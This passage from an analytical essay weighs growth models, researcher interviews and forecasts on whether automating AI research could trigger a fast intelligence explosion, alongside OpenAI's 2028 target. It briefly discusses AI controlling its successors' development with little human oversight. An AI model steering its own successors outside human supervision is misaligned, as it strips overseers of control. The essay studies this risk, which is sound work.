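The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, and its plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to about 1 to 4 because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and improvements that make AI more capable, not just cheaper.

These are weak foundations for a forecast. Epoch counted researchers by how many people published papers, which doesn't account for how good they were. The upward adjustments are also informed guesses. Each could as much as double the estimate, so together they could raise a software return of 1.4 to almost 6.

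Eth and Davidson also calculated how fast software would improve if the first doubling after automation took a month and researchers never duplicated each other's work. With a software return of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With a return of 0.7, progress would slow, and the doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. By their rough estimate, that is comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

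The return must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first automated researchers will be close to that limit. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used almost 10^26. If a brain can learn that much with about a hundredth of the computation, AI training could probably become much more efficient.

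### Compute and other bottlenecks

The historical estimates all come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that Epoch's figures attribute to researchers may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. Eth and Davidson treat this as a serious objection. To express it in the growth rule, suppose that research needs both researchers and experiments, and that extra researchers are useless when experiments are scarce. If the number of chips is fixed, the contribution of *L* then stops growing, and the exponent drops from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β. In the earlier case that accelerated, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. If the first doubling still took six months, ten doublings would take about 37 years instead of three.

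Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it once the result is clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

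The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If each new generation of AI needs tests at close to its own size, the computing power needed for a useful experiment grows as fast as the models do. Some past discoveries may also have been easy because new chips let researchers experiment at new scales, and they couldn't keep making discoveries this way with a fixed stock of chips. After accounting for these points, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of the software return to between about 0.5 and 2. If λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take about a century at the bottom of that range and about two years at the top.

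Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI developers can replace computing power with researchers' work. In their basic model, labour was a good substitute for compute, so automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute became almost perfect complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The data on research compute and wages were poor, and the study neither confirms nor rules out the objection that a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion.

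Training time is another potential bottleneck. The main training run for a leading model can take months, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of building larger models. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if training can keep getting shorter forever, which Ord doubts. Efficiency gains used to shorten training also cannot be used to make models more capable. Eth and Davidson estimate, based on a separate model by Davidson, that the need to retrain would make the period between the first automated researchers and superhuman AI one to three times as long.

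Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown. Developers will probably keep buying chips, which would make acceleration more likely, while a pause like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 would make it less likely.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that research productivity would have to rise by about 15% with each extra point for acceleration to sustain itself. They put the recent gain at about 9% per point, which is too low.

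The 15% threshold is based on the compute needed to raise a model's score by one point. Across the models in Epoch's data, scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase, so one point requires roughly 15% more compute (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Cunningham and colleagues assume that making algorithms 15% more efficient has the same effect as using 15% more compute. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. If a one-point improvement in AI makes research at least 15% more productive, the loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips. To meet this threshold, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored one point above Opus 4.7, would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than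 Opus 4.7 did.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

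Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The estimate appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to a different model, Opus 4.8. The estimate also measures help with people's tasks, and research depends on experiments as well as people's work. If the gain were 1.55 times, as the Redwood author guesses, it would be only about 3% per point.

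The 9% may instead understate the value of the latest points, because it is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the return has probably been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

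The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, which is also uncertain. They used a 2024 estimate of threefold improvement a year, but they list other estimates that range from well below threefold to tenfold. The table recalculates the threshold for some of these rates, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per point |
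|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 14% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At the highest rate, the 9% estimate would be above the threshold and the conclusion would reverse. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If developers need much more effort for the same progress, the return on that effort is lower and the threshold is higher. So the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether an explosion has begun.

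Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. If the code that runs a training job already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could make the job only twice as fast. Once AI had exhausted the easy parts, progress would depend on the others. METR found this pattern on a small scale in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model made cheap gains at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result for the agents comes from a single run.

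Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the results, but remain much weaker at work that is hard to score. AI research could then accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed. World output would look ordinary, as Yudkowsky expected, but the AI could not outdo people at everything. Yudkowsky's scenario would require the narrow gains to lead to broad ones, perhaps because the AI discovered how to learn new subjects quickly.

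More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. In their model, this economic loop can push total progress past the threshold even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Growth would be slower this way, because data centres take time to build, and would be close to what Christiano described.

### More researchers or better ones

The growth rule assumes that enough weak researchers are equivalent to one strong researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

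An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks, and little work gets done on each. The return to each kind of progress must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability (uncertainty range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew values from these ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. The speed of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

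The model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which are the basis of the main objections to a software explosion, so the 49% is not a forecast. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons and may be too high if Naam is right that agents' unaided work inside laboratories improves more slowly.

In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and an explosion can still happen if it shrinks fast enough. The model therefore has no moment when AI becomes a full researcher and the explosion begins. The outcome depends on how quickly the human share falls and how quickly the machines' work becomes cheaper.

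In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) also finds that the turning point need not come at any particular level of ability. His model has a reproduction number, which measures how much an improvement in AI helps the next round of research relative to how much harder that research has become. It works like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy, with the same threshold of 1. More money and chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress does not prove that AI is driving it. An AI system could also pass the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration.

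Unlike the nuclear analogy, Burtsev's model includes the generation time. The length of a development cycle limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow, no matter how much research a developer does. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the effect takes at least 3.8 cycles to double, or about 23 months if each cycle takes six months.

Burtsev's model also bears on whether one project would pull far ahead. Improvements can spread between laboratories, so the whole field can pass the threshold even when no single laboratory has. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of its original effect there in the next round, and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined reproduction number would be 1.1. In that case, the leaks that Hanson expected would spread the gains and also speed up the takeoff.

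### What would decide the speed

If an automated researcher arrived in March 2028, the progress that followed could either fade or accelerate, so its arrival alone would not settle the speed of takeoff. The outcome would depend on the return to research on a fixed stock of compute, which is *r* in the growth rule.

The exact value of *r* matters, as well as whether it exceeds 1. Suppose automation cuts the first doubling to one month and nothing limits the generation time. At *r* = 1.2, software would begin to double in a day after about seven and a half months and 25 doublings, a 33-million-fold improvement. At *r* = 1.5, it would reach that pace after about three months and ten doublings. Yudkowsky's takeoff of "weeks or hours" requires either a high return or an enormous gain at the moment of automation, and in both cases the generation time has to become very short. If new models still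 take months to train, a high return could make each generation much better than the last, but there could not be many generations in a week.

Measuring the return in 2028 would not be conclusive either. Ord shows that growth over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out a later explosion, because the return may change as AI improves. He recommends that developers report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays does not provide any of these figures.

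## Interviews, surveys and forecasts

Developers have not published the figures that the growth models need, so many people rely on the judgement of AI researchers and forecasters. Most of them have estimated when AI will take over AI research, but fewer have estimated how fast progress would be afterwards.

### Twenty-five interviews before the targets

In August and September 2025, shortly before OpenAI announced its dates, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about automating AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

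Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, and 11 people discussed compute as a possible limit. The share who "took an explosion seriously" is therefore very high if that means accepting the possibility, but much lower if it means expecting one without major reservations.

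Seventeen people described a gradual path from tools that help with coding to systems that run complete research cycles, but their predictions diverged after that point. One company researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected the change to be much more gradual. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 had much the same difficulty.

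Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A former company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said raising the subject could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers probably know more about recent progress, but they also have more incentive to believe that it will lead to automated research.

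The sample is too small and too selective to represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. People who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. One author working alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

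The interviews also cannot show whether OpenAI's dates changed anyone's mind, because nobody repeated the interviews after OpenAI announced the dates. Pachocki had already said publicly that OpenAI planned to build automated researchers, so participants could have taken the plan into account before they knew the dates.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated steps to an automated researcher. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then pursues open-ended research on its own, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The first two stages resemble OpenAI's intern and automated researcher, but OpenAI put eighteen months between them, and in the scenario the gap is less than a year.

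Co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. He said that when they began writing, the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date by which Kokotajlo thought the event was 50% likely to have happened.

The scenario's detail made it easier to check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo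 were grading their own work, though they chose the lower average and admitted misses. For example, the scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not done so.

They convert the pace into dates with a simple rule:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

In *AI 2027*, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this takes 28 months, until August 2027, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028. At 65%, the two dates are December 2027 and mid-2029. OpenAI's target of March 2028 falls between coding automation and superintelligence in both cases, so the company's plan looks much like *AI 2027* running somewhat late. These dates assume the same pace at every stage, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the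 later stages further.

In February, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research scored only 17%, much further behind than the other measures, and a critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025, but that its contribution had since grown at about the rate they expected. Nine months later, they concluded that AI's contribution at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. AI had improved a great deal in between, but Lifland had also described this measure as more of an educated guess, so some of the swing probably comes from how hard it is to measure.

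### How their forecasts moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts moved to later dates during 2025, then to much earlier ones in 2026. In January 2026, a few months after OpenAI set its dates, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026) reported that they now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

The table shows the two men's median forecasts, except in the last row, where they gave a likely year. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced system, so useful that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

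| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to METR's faster time-horizon trend and the strength of new coding agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland also noted that some company researchers they respected expected automated AI research even sooner. They gave this a little weight, because if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it.

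In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Its simplest version assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. A speed-up of only 1.5 in August would delay that date by one doubling, to October 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would instead bring it forward to November 2027.

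A reader objected that AI making programmers faster does not show that it can work without them. An AI that could do only 95% of the work could make a team much faster, but a company that dismissed its programmers would finish nothing because the AI could not do the other 5%.

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. They now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

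A result this unlikely under a model may mean that the model is wrong, but it is also a reason to check the measurement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 95% confidence interval for the growth of Anthropic's capability index was 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

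METR found that people still controlled the research and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on AI going from assisting researchers to replacing them within about a year. Lifland and colleagues made several extrapolations, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

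The report may also explain why Epoch AI's public index shows no recent acceleration. The commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single step up at Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. One forecaster in the 2025 interviews had said it would be a sign of fast takeoff if companies kept very advanced systems for internal use. However, METR's three newest models had finished training only between July and October, so Anthropic may not have had time to release them.

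Even these forecasters expected a takeoff far longer than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours". In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. In August they lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff after accounting for the time needed to retrain models. By November they had moved the other way, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A takeoff of a year or two would still be too quick for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano's test requires.

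### Clark's estimate

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. By this he meant an AI powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that an AI might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least with a model well behind the frontier.

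Clark relied mainly on public test results. One test measures how much AI can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's models achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another test, AI systems trained small models to do better on set tests. The best scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by human experts scored 51%. The tasks in both cases have clear scores, which makes them much easier to automate than choosing what to study.

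Clark answered that objection by arguing that most AI research doesn't need brilliant ideas. Developers enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and AI is already good at much of this work. He conceded that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, and that AI limited to routine engineering would improve itself more slowly. His estimate is therefore weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than it appears, because an AI could build its successor without human help and still take a year to do it.

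Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon be this capable. He also knows more about the work than most forecasters. Readers can check the public evidence he cites, but not how he got from it to 60%, because he did not derive the number from a model.

### The joint paper of September 2026

Clark and Pachocki wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 20 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The paper, published in the same month that OpenAI announced its intern, defined an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

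The paper answers its main question with "Preliminary evidence suggests that it could" and gives no probability. It makes a stronger claim about automation itself, which is that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some "tentative extrapolations", based mainly on METR's time horizons, suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that last months. Chan and colleagues also wrote that AI had not yet made research productive enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

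They thought the evidence on diminishing returns supported the possibility of an explosion, but that the evidence on compute was mixed. They had no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and no data showing which tasks would stay hard to automate.

They calculated that if diminishing returns were the only obstacle, full automation would make progress ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, although the paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers multiplied output by only 1.62, with the same software return, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and eight months.

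People from rival companies and universities were willing to sign the same cautious statement, but the paper does not show that each of them reached that view independently. Two of the 22 authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already argued that a software explosion was plausible, and three listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Commercial interest does not easily explain everything in the paper, because its policy proposals, which include mandatory reporting and ways to limit automated research, would restrict those companies.

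### Panels with much later dates

Larger groups of forecasters have given later dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

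The Institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could run a research laboratory long before it met that standard in law, teaching and management. The 2050 date also excludes cases where AGI does not arrive this century. With those cases included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The Institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

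In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collectively predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had contributed to the first forecast and 1,900 to the second. The second milestone requires passing a harder test that includes assembling a model car, which an automated AI researcher would not need to do. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, so even a large group of them may not be representative.

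| Source | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best human ones | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI that automates months-long research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively |
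| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |

The first three forecasts are for AI that can do AI research, and all fall within about a year of OpenAI's target. The last two are for broader abilities. Because different people made the forecasts, the table does not show that anyone expects a gap of years between AI that can do AI research and AI with these broader abilities, which would be a prediction of a long takeoff. The panels answered before METR's November report.

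### Whether the targets changed anyone's forecast

Clark cited OpenAI's intern target as evidence for his forecast. He listed it last, along with similar plans at other companies and the hundreds of billions of dollars behind them, and concluded that people should expect at least some progress. He reasonably treated the target as a sign of effort. But because his forecast rests partly on OpenAI's plans, the two are not independent reasons to expect automated research by 2028.

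Kokotajlo and Lifland did not mention the target among their reasons for moving their dates in April, and in November they gave the most weight to METR's report. They revised their forecasts mainly in response to measurements of what AI could do.

Nobody appears to have asked the same group the same question just before and just after 28 October 2025. The second round would have had to come soon after that date, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released stronger models over the following months, and those could have caused any later change of mind.

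## How fast-takeoff thinkers read the targets

OpenAI's target dates may have changed few forecasts, but they bear on who was right in the old dispute. Fast-takeoff thinkers had predicted for decades that developers would automate AI research as soon as they could. OpenAI, a leading developer, now has a schedule for doing this, which many people had dismissed as science fiction.

The best-known fast-takeoff thinkers do not appear to have claimed that the targets vindicate them. Neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, the president of his institute, seems to have commented publicly on the two target dates, either after OpenAI announced them in October 2025 or after it said in September 2026 that it had its automated research intern. The case for vindication comes from other people and from arguments that Yudkowsky's side made before OpenAI set the dates.

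### From science fiction to a schedule

The prediction follows from simple reasoning about motives. One participant in an online debate about takeoff argued that a company with a very clever AI would first give it the company's own work. People would supply the money, chips and instructions at every step. Recursive self-improvement would happen because people were in control, without any machine having to escape. This is a fair description of what OpenAI is doing.

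OpenAI has adopted the vocabulary of fast-takeoff thinkers. In September 2026, it wrote that progress toward "aligned RSI" (recursive self-improvement) was important for its mission, and that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that comments by Altman and Elon Musk had brought fresh attention to "the singularity", a term once associated mostly with science fiction.

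Investors have followed by funding companies that work on self-improving AI. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Discovery Loop, which has money and computing power from Google, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

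Some critics of the fast-takeoff camp also give it credit. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, thinks fear of AI self-improvement is leading to bad policy. Yet he grants in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that the people who hold this fear "have gotten an awful lot about AI right so far".

Fast-takeoff thinkers correctly predicted what developers would want, and that developers would pursue self-improvement before knowing how to make it safe. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to do so safely, but it also reports strong progress toward its 2028 goal. Neither of the thinkers' predictions concerns speed, however, and the most famous forecast of a singularity was gradual. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, wrote in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would merge around 2045, sixteen years later. If events have made self-improvement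 a serious possibility, they support Kurzweil's slow version as well as Yudkowsky's fast one.

Ball also thinks people confuse "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into its own production, with AI controlling the development of its successors under little or no human oversight. He points out that AI researchers have long used AI to improve AI. He is much more worried about AI controlling its successors' development, and wants laws to prevent it. OpenAI now describes the 2028 system as a researcher working under human supervision, which is closer to weak recursion than to what Ball fears.

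### Reactions since the dates

Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a newsletter essay from March 2026, makes a milder version of the vindication argument and mentions OpenAI's dates. According to the essay, people in Washington and Westminster chuckle at talk of self-improving AI and joke about Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, while researchers in San Francisco take it very seriously. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told *TIME* that recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense was already "a present phenomenon". OpenAI had said that one of its models helped build itself, and Google DeepMind had said that one of its models made its own training more efficient.

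The essay then describes how full automation might speed up research. Companies are short of talented researchers, and even the best can't work around the clock. With a large number of automated researchers, breakthroughs that now come every few months might come every few weeks, and later every few days.

Transformer's essay also gives reasons for doubt. OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of the problems in a test built from obstacles the company's own researchers had faced. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, and limited compute might slow everything down. Yet the essay confidently predicts that once a takeoff starts, "there will be no time left to think". That holds only if the takeoff is fast, which the rest of the essay treats as uncertain.

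An online exchange from around the same time shows that people can agree on the mechanism and still disagree about dates. One person compared the first self-improving agents to sparks in a forest during a drought, and expected AGI before 2028. Another replied that most sparks go out, and thought the one to watch was the automation of routine AI research. It could use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which this person considered the only method that reliably teaches language models a wide range of deep new skills. This person's median date for AGI was still 2032 or 2033, and a clearer idea of how an explosion might start had not made it earlier.

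Reactions became much stronger in November, after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) wrote that the report had "spooked a lot of rationalists" and linked to a post by Kokotajlo as an example. invertedpassion thinks a crude form of self-improvement is already under way, in which agents help with every part of reinforcement learning. But the post also warns that Anthropic was about to go public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate.

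The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more than most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. His reasons are AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and evidence of acceleration like METR's. People who have come to expect something like a fast takeoff have mostly been persuaded by what AI has done, as Kokotajlo and Lifland were when they revised their forecasts.

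### When the clock starts

In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives were wrong". In his post, which appears in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he described these narratives as predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become godlike. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He thought such leapfrogging should be impossible if one company achieved a rapid takeoff.

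Fast-takeoff thinkers answer that no company had yet built an automated AI researcher. A participant in another online discussion gave this answer wearily, as a point already made many times. The participant said nobody had expected sudden change until AI could do AI research and improve itself. They admitted being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but thought most of the old dispute had been about something else.

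The comment appears to predate OpenAI's dates. The writer thought AI was doing only a tiny bit of AI research, and gave as examples AlphaChip (a Google system that designs parts of chips), code written by AI, and artificial training data. By the time OpenAI set its dates, coding agents would have been the obvious example. In 2021, Yudkowsky had also allowed for smooth trends before an abrupt change, so the argument was not invented after the targets to account for them.

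In a related exchange, one person agreed that nobody had yet seen how steep the curve of self-improvement would be, but thought the world already looked different from the one people had imagined in 2010. AI would be everywhere by the time self-improvement began, so the first self-improving system would probably have strong rivals and might never gain a decisive lead over them. This person suspected that Yudkowsky and his allies would have 
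talked past Christiano less, and he past them, if they had pictured such a world.

The argument also depends on a moment when the clock starts, which is hard to identify. Another participant could not imagine a "magical threshold" between AI doing 99.99% of a person's work and AI doing all of it. Amdahl's law supports this doubt. If AI did 99% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would already go 100 times as fast. At 99.99%, it would go 10,000 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come while people were still doing part of the work. The person who had made the clock argument conceded that it was all a matter of degree.

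If automation is a matter of degree, the years of partial automation are evidence about takeoff speed, but only weak evidence. In the growth models, software's first doubling can take the same time whether progress is about to fade or accelerate sharply. The fast-takeoff thinkers are therefore right that smooth progress up to 2026 is compatible with a fast takeoff later.

But the clock argument undermines the claim of vindication. OpenAI's target dates, and its announcement that it had an automated research intern, also belong to the period before machines do AI research by themselves. If nothing in that period can show how fast a takeoff will be, neither can the targets. Someone who dismisses years of smooth progress but counts the targets as confirmation is applying the clock argument only to unwelcome evidence.

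### A 2:1 bet on the order of events

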